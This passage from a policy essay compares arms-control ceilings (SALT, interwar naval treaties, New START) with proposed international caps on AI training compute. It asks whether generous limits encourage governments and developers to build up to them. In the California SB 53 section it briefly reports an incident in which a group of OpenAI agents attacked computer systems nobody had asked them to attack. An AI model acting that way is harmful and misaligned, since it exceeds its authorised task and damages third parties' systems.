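Kissinger believed that a cap had to come before cuts, and he gave the NSC a good example in September 1974. If the two countries agreed to reach 2,000 launchers by 1985, with no limit in the meantime, the Soviet Union could build up to 2,800 by 1984 and promise to make all its reductions in the last year. An interim ceiling would prevent that. In January 1975, Colby's analysts thought there might be a chance to negotiate reductions in both MIRVed missiles and the total if the Soviet Union slowed its MIRV programme in the early 1980s, as most of them expected.

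Carter came to share this view after 1977. In a speech to Congress that the Heritage Foundation quoted, he called SALT II indispensable for moving to much deeper cuts. START eventually required such cuts. To reach its limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles, the Soviet Union had to give up 900 and the United States 646. The two countries also agreed to limit heavy missiles to 154, close to the number Moscow had refused in 1977.

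But an interim ceiling can also delay reductions. Schlesinger expected critics to say that the accord would weaken the incentive to reduce until 1980. Kissinger wanted to speak calmly about reductions and avoid seeming too anxious for changes until the two governments had signed the agreement, which took more than four years. Once they had agreed on a number, anyone who proposed a lower one seemed to be going back on a bargain, as the Soviets objected when Carter did.

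This delay probably did not make the total number of launchers much higher. Both countries were already near 2,400, neither total grew much, and Soviet leaders showed no interest in deep cuts in 1974. Colby's analysts did not expect them even to discuss further reductions in that round.

The delay did more harm with MIRVs. The Soviet Union had about 10 MIRVed ICBMs at the end of 1974 and 608 by June 1979. A limit of 550 would have required Soviet leaders to change a plan in 1974, but by 1979 it would have required them to destroy missiles they had just paid for. Kissinger's example of a force that grows before it shrinks assumes that a ceiling stops the growth. The Vladivostok limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles was too far above the Soviet force to do that, so while it was in place the Soviet Union deployed the missiles that later negotiators had to remove.

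## Naval tonnage limits and New START: when a ceiling becomes a target

Under SALT, planners rarely based the size of their forces on the ceilings. In 1934, by contrast, the United States Congress set the official size of the navy at the maximum that two naval treaties allowed. The evidence from New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces from 2011 to 2026, is more mixed. In the last data Russia gave the United States, it had 160 fewer deployed launchers than the treaty allowed, but only one fewer warhead.

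### An American navy far below its limits

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The London treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also postponed replacing old capital ships until after 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The table compares the American limits with the new construction that Congress specified in 1934.

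| Category | American limit (tons) | Specified in the 1934 Act (tons) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | – |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 15,000 |
| Cruisers | 323,500 | – (six left over from a 1929 law) |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 99,200 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 35,530 |

The limits add up to about 1,186,000 tons. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1966), the United States had 372 warships totalling 1,038,660 tons at the end of 1933, 12 per cent below the limits. But the limits were for under-age ships, which generally meant less than 20 years old for large surface ships, 16 for small ones and 13 for submarines. Of the 372 ships, 288 were too old, including nearly all the destroyers and submarines. The other 84 totalled 708,550 tons, 40 per cent below the limits. The old destroyers, like the B-52s in the Arizona desert, made the force look closer to its limit than it was.

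The shortfall arose because the United States built hardly any warships for a decade. *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944) gives the number of warships each signatory started or funded between the Washington conference and the beginning of 1929: 125 for Japan, 119 for France, 82 for Italy, 74 for Britain and 11 for the United States. Senator David Walsh chaired the naval committee and wanted a strong navy after the war, and his figures count a submarine and a cruiser equally, but the American number is low by any measure.

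Much of the foreign building was in cruisers and smaller ships, which the Washington treaty did not limit. The U.S. Naval Institute thought the other signatories had shifted money and shipyard capacity from battleships to these ships. If so, this was a clearer case of diversion than most that critics found in SALT.

### Congress adopts the limit

In July 1930, when the Senate was considering the London treaty, Senator Walsh proposed a resolution in favour of substantially completing, by the end of 1936, the heavy cruisers, carriers, destroyers and submarines the treaty permitted. The Senate rejected the resolution, but only after the treaty's supporters had promised to help bring the navy up to its permitted strength. In May 1932 the Senate voted 44 to 21 for a bill to authorize such a programme, but the House took no action on it.

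The Vinson–Trammell Act succeeded two years later. The Senate passed it by 65 votes to 18, according to Voteview's *73rd Congress > Senate > Vote 131*, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 27 March 1934. The opening clause of U.S. Congress' *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy* (1934) sets the navy's composition "at the limit prescribed by those treaties". The president could replace ships whenever the treaties allowed it, and the secretary of the navy had to submit yearly budget estimates for the ships that Congress had authorized. The Act came close to creating an obligation to stay up to a ceiling. Ford spoke of such an obligation in 1974, though no law or treaty contained one.

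In March of that year, the Harvard Crimson reported that the bill provided for 102 ships, at an estimated cost of $400 million to $900 million, and 1,184 aircraft for another $96 million. The newspaper expected the fleet to reach treaty strength within five years. An encyclopedia article, *The Vinson-Trammel Act*, also gives 102 ships but puts the building period at eight years.

Roosevelt (1934), in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, played this down. He pointed out that the Act appropriated no money and said Congress had approved building "up to and not beyond" treaty strength. He hoped the 1935 naval conference would agree on reductions. The Act let him suspend building to comply with a new agreement, except for ships already under construction, because Congress did not want to repeat the scrapping of unfinished battleships that followed the 1922 treaty.

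Roosevelt defended a large naval building programme to a public wary of one, mainly by arguing that it stayed within two arms limitation treaties. This is as clear an example of a ceiling used as a licence as any in the SALT debates.

### Japan, the Depression and the treaties

The limits can't explain the timing, because they were the same in 1930, 1932 and 1934. The Senate rejected Walsh's resolution in 1930 but passed a similar bill in 1932, eight months after Japan began its conquest of Manchuria. In January 1934, *Full Strength*, a news report from Washington in Papers Past, described a rapid change in American opinion. Observers expected the Vinson bill to pass because of Roosevelt's support, the unrest in the Far East and Japan's preparations to ask for parity with Britain and the United States.

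The Depression made the cost easier to accept. In 1933 Roosevelt set aside $238 million from a relief fund meant to create jobs, and the navy used it for 32 ships, mostly replacements. The rebuilding had begun before Congress adopted treaty strength as its standard. The 1934 Act required government yards to build alternate ships in each category, unless the president thought this was against the public interest. A congressman with a navy yard in or near his district had won a similar rule for a cruiser bill in 1928.

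The treaties did supply the size of the programme. In 1934, a Congress that wanted a stronger navy could use a figure the Senate had already approved instead of working out how many destroyers the country needed.

It is hard to say whether Congress would have chosen a lower figure in 1934 without a treaty limit. The treaties expired at the end of 1936, and in May 1938 Congress raised the permitted tonnage by about 23 per cent, with 28 senators and 100 representatives voting against. But Japan had invaded the rest of China by then, so the 1938 vote is a poor guide to what Congress would have done four years earlier. The limit may well have been a cap on the programme as well as a target for it.

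Congress adopted the treaty ceiling as a planning target too late for the US Navy to reach it while the treaties were in force. In 1937 the navy still had three carriers, ten cruisers and 41 destroyers under construction.

### Russia under New START

New START took effect in February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its limits: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and heavy bombers, including empty launchers. It counted the warheads each missile actually carried, whereas SALT II had counted missiles by type. But it counted each bomber as one warhead whatever its load, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The New START Treaty*.

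In the minority views printed in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, Senate opponents of New START wrote that the treaty in effect required only the United States to make reductions. They also thought its limits were too "porous and permissive" to put an effective ceiling on Russia's modernization programme.

New START's critics were right that the reductions in deployed forces would fall on the United States. The first exchange of data showed Russia already below both limits on deployed forces and the United States above both. In a Senate speech, *New START Treaty*, Kyl (2011) called the agreement perhaps the first treaty between the two countries to produce only American reductions.

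The table shows the two governments' declared figures. Those up to 2014 come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* for the first exchange, and from the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011, 2012, 2013 and 2015 editions) for the later ones.

| Date | Russian launchers (limit 700) | Russian warheads (limit 1,550) | US launchers | US warheads |
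|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2011 | 521 | 1,537 | 882 | 1,800 |
| September 2011 | 516 | 1,566 | 822 | 1,790 |
| September 2012 | 491 | 1,499 | 806 | 1,722 |
| March 2013 | 492 | 1,480 | 792 | 1,654 |
| September 2014 | 528 | 1,643 | 794 | 1,642 |
| September 2021 | 527 | 1,458 | 665 | 1,389 |
| March 2022 | 526 | 1,474 | 686 | 1,515 |
| September 2022 | 540 | 1,549 | 659 | 1,420 |

New START left Russia room to add 179 launchers in February 2011, but by September 2022 Russia had added only 19. Before the treaty existed, FAS had expected Russia to fall well below 500 launchers within five years and to put more warheads on each missile to keep some parity with the United States.

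Russia has been slow to replace its old missiles. The Sarmat, a heavy missile meant to succeed the SS-18, was due in 2018. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Russia announced the missile's first known successful flight test in four years.

Russia's warhead count came close to the limit of 1,550, but it had started only 13 below, at 1,537 in February 2011. By September 2011 it was above the limit, which Kristensen, in *New START Data*, found surprising. It was below the limit in September 2012 and March 2013, then above it again in September 2014. This was legal because the limit did not apply until February 2018, by which time both countries had met it.

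Russia's last declared total of 1,549 may be partly due to chance, although it looks like exact planning. Russia had declared 75 fewer six months earlier, and the American total rose by 126 and then fell by 95 within a year. Submarines and missiles entering and leaving service probably cause most of these swings.

The limit probably held down the number of warheads Russia deployed. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could deploy up to 60 per cent more warheads on the missiles and bombers it already has. Its total was just under the limit, so Russia was more likely holding back than building up. It also did not obviously shift its effort to shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not count. American officials predicted a significant increase in these weapons five years ago, but it has not happened.

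Under New START, the United States reduced its deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers from 1,124 in February 2011 to 800 in 2022, exactly the treaty's limit for that category. When a ceiling requires cuts, a government may cut only as far as the ceiling, so a limit can also set the size of a force that is shrinking.

New START also involved a concession on new weapons. President Barack Obama submitted a ten-year modernization plan, and Kyl said that some senators had supported the treaty because of it. The committee's dissenters believed that Obama favoured the plan only to win those votes. Moynihan had described the same kind of bargain under SALT. But New START required American cuts, so a president may have to offer such compensation even when the ceiling is low.

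### Since the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, but the United States rejected the offer. Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Russian officials said Russia would continue to observe the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*.

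Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not talking and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Agreeing on that need falls far short of agreeing on a new ceiling.

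Estimates from early 2026 show no large buildup. Kristensen and colleagues put Russia at about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads in March, and *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* puts the United States at about 1,770 deployed warheads in February. Neither figure is directly comparable with the treaty's limit of 1,550, because both include bomber weapons that the treaty left out. The Russian estimate for missiles alone is 1,596, slightly over the limit, although Kristensen and colleagues say Russia appears to remain below it. The estimate isn't precise enough to show whether Russia is over the limit.

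These estimates also come too soon after the treaty's end to test its effect. Russia could arm its bombers within days, but fully loading its submarines could take months and reconfiguring its land-based missiles several years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, both countries had planned their modernization assuming that neither would exceed New START levels. Kissinger had claimed in 1974 that ceilings would shape planning this way. The two countries' assumption may not last, since Kristensen and colleagues mention an American decision to increase the arsenal, which they link to Russia's modernization and nuclear threats.

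### Why governments filled some limits and not others

The amount of headroom doesn't explain the difference. The US Navy was 40 per cent below its limit in modern tonnage when Congress set out to close the gap, while Russia was 26 per cent below its launcher limit in 2011 and left most of that room unused.

Rivalry mattered in the naval case, where support for building to the limit grew as Japan became more threatening. But hostility alone was not enough to make a country build to its limit. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, after eight years of worsening relations with the United States, and that September it was still 160 launchers below the New START limit.

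Cost fits the evidence better. A new Russian launcher requires a missile and a silo, vehicle or submarine to carry it, and Russian industry was already behind on replacing existing launchers. Russia can take a warhead from storage, where it keeps about 810 strategic ones. It stayed close to the warhead limit, which was cheap to fill, and far below the launcher limit, which was expensive. Similarly, the United States came near 2,400 under SALT only by counting bombers it had already retired. The navy was expensive to rebuild in 1934, but shipbuilding also created jobs during the Depression.

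The military value of the counted item is hard to separate from its cost. Carl Vinson, the representative from Georgia who wrote the naval bill, told the House that over-age ships would be "floating coffins" in battle against modern ones. Building to treaty strength therefore gave the navy ships it wanted anyway. Extra launchers were less useful to Russia, which already had almost all its permitted warheads on 540 launchers. Another 160 launchers would not have let it deploy more warheads. They would have made the force harder to destroy in a first strike, but Russia evidently did not think this was worth the cost.

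The evidence is weakest for the political appeal of equality as a reason to build up to a ceiling. The United States was entitled to parity with Britain from 1922 but did little to reach it for eleven years. Kristensen and colleagues list parity among Russia's motives for modernizing, yet Russia had 361 fewer deployed launchers than the United States in 2011 and 119 fewer in 2022. Equality may have mattered more in 1934 because Japan was building ships and about to demand a better ratio, which made the American shortfall look dangerous as well as embarrassing.

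This evidence suggests that a government is most likely to build up to a ceiling when it fears a rival, wants the counted weapons for their own sake and can easily fund them. It then uses the ceiling to decide how much to ask for. But two cases can't establish this. Japan's expansion, the Depression and a president who favoured the navy all came within a few years of each other, so we can't tell which mattered most to the vote of 1934. Russian launchers and warheads differ in both cost and military value, and no force under New START rose to its limit from well below.

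A government that is frightened, able to pay and keen on the weapons would probably build them even without a treaty ceiling, as Congress did in 1938. These three conditions may therefore be what any arms buildup requires, and the treaty may affect only its size.

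## Would developers and governments build up to a generous AI compute ceiling?

If governments capped training compute well above what developers use today, developers would probably grow towards the cap. Most of that growth would happen without a cap too, because developers hope to profit from it. The conditions that seem to lead governments to fill a limit (a feared rival, a real use for the counted item and the money to pay for it) are already present in AI. A ceiling might add slightly to the growth, mainly by strengthening China's claim to American chips and by giving lenders and legislators a number to plan around. It would also become less restrictive quickly, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute.

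### Proposed ceilings

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The clearest proposal for a generous ceiling comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) suggested limiting the compute behind any AI model to 10^27 FLOP, which he said was more than any existing system had used. He also suggested limiting the speed of any AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second, which by his rough conversion takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

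Aguirre proposes that the United States first pause larger runs, then negotiate an agreement with China and the other countries that make advanced chips. The chips themselves would report their use to an international agency, which could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms or raise it if that seemed safe.

His counting rules are stricter than the usual practice of counting only the compute used in one training run. A model's total also includes the compute used to prepare its data and to train any other model whose outputs it learned from, unless a person significantly changed those outputs first. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, uses its outputs to train a second model with another 4 × 10^26, and then uses the second model's outputs to train a third in the same way. The third model's total is 12 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the limit, although each run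 used less than half of it. But experimental models that researchers train and discard don't count.

Two better-known proposals left leading developers no room to grow. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a ban on systems above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21 upwards. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released by OpenAI that March, at about 2 × 10^25, or twenty times the limit. The companion plan, *Taking control* (2023), called on the United States and Britain to adopt national caps first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, also chose 10^24 FLOP in its 2025 draft agreement, when leading models used far more. Limits like these can't license growth at the frontier, because they would require developers there to stop or scale back, leaving only smaller developers room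 to grow.

Several prominent proposals from 2026 limit something other than the size of a training run:

- The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July, imagines a deal between the United States and China in which each side sees the other's AI research and they negotiate over whatever looks dangerous.
- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested minimum shares for American companies, such as 70 per cent of compute for serving customers and 25 per cent for openly published safety work. That would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else.
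- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for limits on the rate of AI progress. Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic.
- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks of loss as a limit. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.
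- Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies spend no more than 15 per cent of their compute on making AI more capable.

A cap on the share of compute that companies can spend on improving capabilities also gives them a reason to build more compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on improving capabilities. Under the 15 per cent cap, it could return to the same absolute amount by expanding its total compute a little more than fourfold, as long as it found customers or other permitted uses for the rest.

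The comparison with arms control is familiar in this debate. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, described *Plan A* as, at its most basic, an arms control deal. But Aguirre lists cheaper hardware, better algorithms and privacy objections as the drawbacks of his own ceiling, not the SALT critics' charge that parties would build up to the limit. In a related complaint on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that frontier models now need so little compute that agreements based on monitoring it may not work. That is closer to Nitze's complaint that the SALT II limits were too high to control arms than to the charge that they caused a buildup.

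### How a training run differs from a launcher

The ceiling of 2,400 limited each country's total number of launchers. Aguirre's limit applies to each model separately, so a company or country could train as many models of 10^27 FLOP as it could afford. His limit is therefore closer to SALT II's cap of ten warheads per missile than to the aggregate ceiling.

Limits on the size of each item can become targets for designers. The Washington treaty of 1922 set no total for cruisers but limited each one to 10,000 tons. Most earlier cruisers had been smaller, and the major navies soon built heavy cruisers close to that size. An admiral who can build only a limited number of ships, and expects rivals to build the largest allowed, has good reason to do the same. This is probably the best historical argument that developers would build up to a compute limit per model. But the argument depends on size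 being decisive, as it was between ships that might fight each other, and a smaller AI model can outperform a larger one if its developer has better methods.

Secrecy is another difference. At Vladivostok both governments knew roughly how many launchers the other had, so they could tell how much headroom a ceiling of 2,400 would leave. AI companies mostly keep their training compute secret, and outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, had estimated that the initial training of one family of Anthropic's Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic released some information in December 2026, he revised his assumptions to allow for about a quarter of that. If negotiators thought the leading models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, they could set a limit of 10^27 to allow roughly threefold headroom and accidentally allow more than tenfold.

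### China and the duty to match

Under SALT, the United States started below the equal ceiling of 2,400 and should have felt pressure to build up to it, but it mostly ignored that pressure. Under an equal compute ceiling, China would face the pressure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of the performance of known AI supercomputers at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent.

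The gap between the largest sites is wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site already had the equivalent of 80,000 in August 2024, so Horinger is more than two years behind by this measure.

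An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, Colossus 2 could complete a run at a limit of 10^27 FLOP in about 25 days, while Horinger would need almost a year. China could therefore train a model at the limit, but only by committing one of its largest sites to that model for most of a year.

Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by three-quarters, to 141,000 H100 equivalents, by early 2028. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, Horinger would fall from 7 per cent of the largest site's capacity to under 3 per cent.

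China can't close this gap simply by deciding to, and an agreed right to train larger models would not give Huawei any more high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's output of computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

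For these reasons, a ceiling would probably add little to China's already strong wish to catch up. It would instead affect the argument over American export controls. If the United States had agreed that both countries may train models with up to 10^27 FLOP, Chinese diplomats could reasonably ask why it was withholding the chips needed to do so. Senator Moynihan made much the same argument about SALT.

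Chip sales could change the balance quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so three million of them would be equivalent to 37 sites the size of Horinger. If an equal ceiling led the United States to relax its export controls that far, the ceiling would have licensed a very large Chinese buildup.

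American supporters of a deal seem to expect the opposite. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on AI safety. A generous equal ceiling could coexist with those controls, but China's right to reach it would be mostly theoretical, as Nixon said of the American right to build up to 2,500 launchers. It is doubtful that Chinese leaders would sign for the sake of such a right, though they might value it as recognition of equal status, which Leon Sloss thought could matter to Soviet leaders.

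*Plan A*, by contrast, deliberately lets the laggards grow. In its scenario, all AI research becomes public, so dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. *Plan A* accepts this growth as part of a bargain to delay superintelligence until 2040. The bargain would intentionally license a buildup, much as Ford and Brezhnev did when they accepted equal MIRV limits that the Soviet Union was far below.

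### Permits, loans and public money

An international ceiling can make a purchase easier to defend only where someone has the power to refuse it. In the 1970s the Pentagon had to ask Congress for every missile, and it helped to be able to say that a treaty allowed it. Most AI developers don't have to ask a legislature for money. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion, and growing revenue and investment have let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than the world's total has grown.

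Local authorities and electricity companies have some of that power, because they decide whether a data centre gets land and a grid connection. But a limit on each training run doesn't restrict the size of a data centre. A site with a million chips could be used to train one enormous model, to train many smaller ones or only to serve customers. A developer could tell a planning board that its models complied with an international agreement, but the board's main concerns are likely to be electricity, water and noise.

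A high ceiling is more likely to encourage building through its effect on lenders. A developer may want to borrow money for a site that will pay off only if it can train models using 8 × 10^26 FLOP, while the bank fears that governments will ban such models before the loan is repaid. A treaty that sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP would reduce that fear and could lower the interest rate. The same treaty would make the bank less willing to finance a site that needed runs of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The ceiling would therefore shift some investment from projects above the limit to projects below it, and could increase total investment if fear of a sudden ban was holding lenders back.

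Publicly funded projects are the closest parallel to the American navy of the 1930s. A government that wants a national AI programme has to decide how large it should be, and ministers may find it easier to ask for the largest model a treaty permits than to justify some other figure. This is most likely in countries that are behind, where governments can't justify a national programme by its profits and may rely on prestige. This is speculation, since no international compute ceiling currently exists.

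California's SB 53 offers a little indirect evidence. It places safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes criticism of this threshold by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. McCandlish said that relying on compute alone had left an incident involving the company Hugging Face outside the rules. In that incident, a group of AI agents from OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A threshold can thus exempt a dangerous system because it was trained with too little compute. But exempting a system is different from endorsing it, and McCandlish did not say that OpenAI had used the threshold to justify anything.

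Under Aguirre's plan, staying below the ceiling would not by itself protect a developer from liability. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be strictly liable for harm those systems cause, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid strict liability by staying at least ten times below the caps, or by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe. Most of the range between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP would therefore be lawful but risky for a leading developer, and developers might build more models near the lower figure than near the higher one.

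### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

A limit on FLOP does not restrict how efficiently a developer uses them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a capability score to each of 179 models and a difficulty score to each of 38 benchmarks, so that a model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. This let them compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. From these scores they estimated that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, had been improving about sixfold a year.

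At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 6 × 6 = 36 times as much compute, or 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP, with today's methods. The table repeats the calculation with two older estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold yearly gain, and Aguirre cites a 2.5-fold gain from image recognition.

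| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain | Value after two years of a 10^27 run, in today's FLOP | Limit that would hold capability constant after two years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aguirre | 2.5 times | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 times | 9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^25 |

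Launchers also became more valuable under SALT, but far more slowly. The average number of warheads on each Soviet launcher or bomber roughly tripled between 1974 and 1985. For a training run, a sixfold yearly gain amounts to a tripling in a little over seven months.

All three estimates are rough, because a single score can't capture everything a model does and the compute figures behind such estimates often come from outsiders. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders have overestimated compute by more for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has been improving faster than they thought.

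Aguirre's proposal and Miotti and Wasil's both anticipate this problem and allow for lowering the limits later. But if efficiency improves sixfold each year, holding capability constant would require cutting the limit from 10^27 to 2.8 × 10^25 within two years. A ceiling that began with plenty of headroom would then have to fall below the amount of compute some developers already use. Carter met strong resistance in 1977 when he tried to lower a ceiling that Soviet leaders regarded as settled, even though he was asking for a cut of about a quarter at most.

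None of this shows that a ceiling would divert effort into algorithms. The efficiency gains came while developers were free to make training runs as large as they liked. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has contributed more than any other factor to the recent growth of AI capabilities. As with MIRVs, most of the growth in what a ceiling left uncounted might have happened anyway. Showing diversion would require evidence that algorithmic progress sped up after the ceiling took effect, or that developers moved staff and money into algorithms because they could no longer train larger models.

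Developers would probably shift to improving their methods once they reached the limit, since that would be the main way left to improve a model. Before that they would have little reason to change, just as a country below 2,400 launchers had little reason to economize on them. Aguirre's rules would make the shift easier because discarded experiments don't count toward the limit. A company could run thousands of small trials to find a better training method, then use it in one large run that stayed within the limit.

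Aguirre expects companies to redirect resources in this way, and he thinks it would be good if they made smaller systems better, more diverse and more specialized. For example, a developer might use half its allowance on a general model and the other half on making it excellent at a narrow range of tasks. Whether this is safer depends on the tasks, since a model specialized for designing proteins could use the same amount of compute as one specialized for breaking into computers.

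### Chips that Nvidia cut down to fit export limits

American export controls on AI chips have already led one company to design products around a limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that reached certain thresholds for both arithmetic speed and data transfer speed. The data transfer threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the speed of Nvidia's A100. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100.

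A year later the United States dropped the test for data exchange and tightened the limits on arithmetic, which restricted both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but more and faster memory. Fast memory is especially useful for running a finished model, and the new limits did not cover it.

Nvidia started with more powerful chips and cut them down to meet the limits, although someone who saw only the specifications might conclude that it was building up to them. Its Chinese customers wanted as much performance as they could get, and without the limits Nvidia would have sold them the A100 and H100. The limits reduced the performance of each chip, though by less than American officials wanted. The case would support the critics' charge about SALT only if a company with a weaker chip had improved it because the limit existed.

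The H20 is better evidence for diversion, since Nvidia reduced what the rules measured and improved something they did not measure. It also suggests that the results of a compute ceiling could be misread. If many developers trained models just under 10^27 FLOP, some might have scaled up because the treaty made that size seem acceptable, while others might have planned 3 × 10^27 and scaled down. The finished models would look the same, so one would need the developers' earlier plans to tell them apart.

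### Companies that buy compute for profit

An AI developer loses money if it trains a larger model than its customers will pay for, even if a treaty allows it. Missiles earned no revenue, so governments had to judge how many were enough by looking at their rivals, and an agreed number could influence that judgement. Developers can also use their sales to judge how much compute is enough.

Kaplan's figures suggest that developers do not simply train the largest models they can. On 4 December 2026, he reported that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN. These models used at most a tenth of the compute allowed by Aguirre's limit, nearly two years after he proposed it.

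Anthropic could probably have trained larger models. Epoch AI lists a site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as reaching the equivalent of 300,000 H100s by June 2025. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 10 days and 10^27 in just over three months. Anthropic also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments, so training one model on the whole site would have displaced some of that work. Still, it mostly chose to use its large supply of compute for something other than bigger training runs. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which matters more as the number of customers grows.

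Two facts suggest that Anthropic did not stay below 10^26 to avoid the duties in California's law, unlike Nvidia, which deliberately stayed below the export limits. Many of the models used considerably less than 10^26, whereas a company avoiding a threshold would tend to stop just short of it. And IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, although the company expects the change to affect its own models more than most.

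The figures cover most, but not all, of the models from a single company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest released model took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that its next large run would take about 1.5 × 10^27. His earlier guesses were too high, but if these are right, Aguirre's limit would restrict Anthropic within about two years of being proposed. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

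Profit also gives developers a reason to grow regardless of any treaty. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer now at 10^26 FLOP would reach 10^27 in about 20 months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used such trends to forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They may have overestimated recent training runs, as others did. But they did not need to assume that the threshold itself would encourage anyone to train larger models, and the same method could produce a forecast for a treaty limit of 10^27 FLOP.

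If developers reached 10^27 FLOP on roughly that schedule, the ceiling would have done little to cause the buildup. Better evidence that the ceiling had licensed a buildup would be a developer or government that had been growing slowly and sped up after the treaty, particularly one with weak sales and a public budget. Chip supply could hide this effect for a while. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to take a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. After that, they could expand only about as fast as manufacturers can make chips, so a developer that wanted to reach the ceiling might have to wait for supply.

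## How a compute ceiling could be written to discourage building up to it

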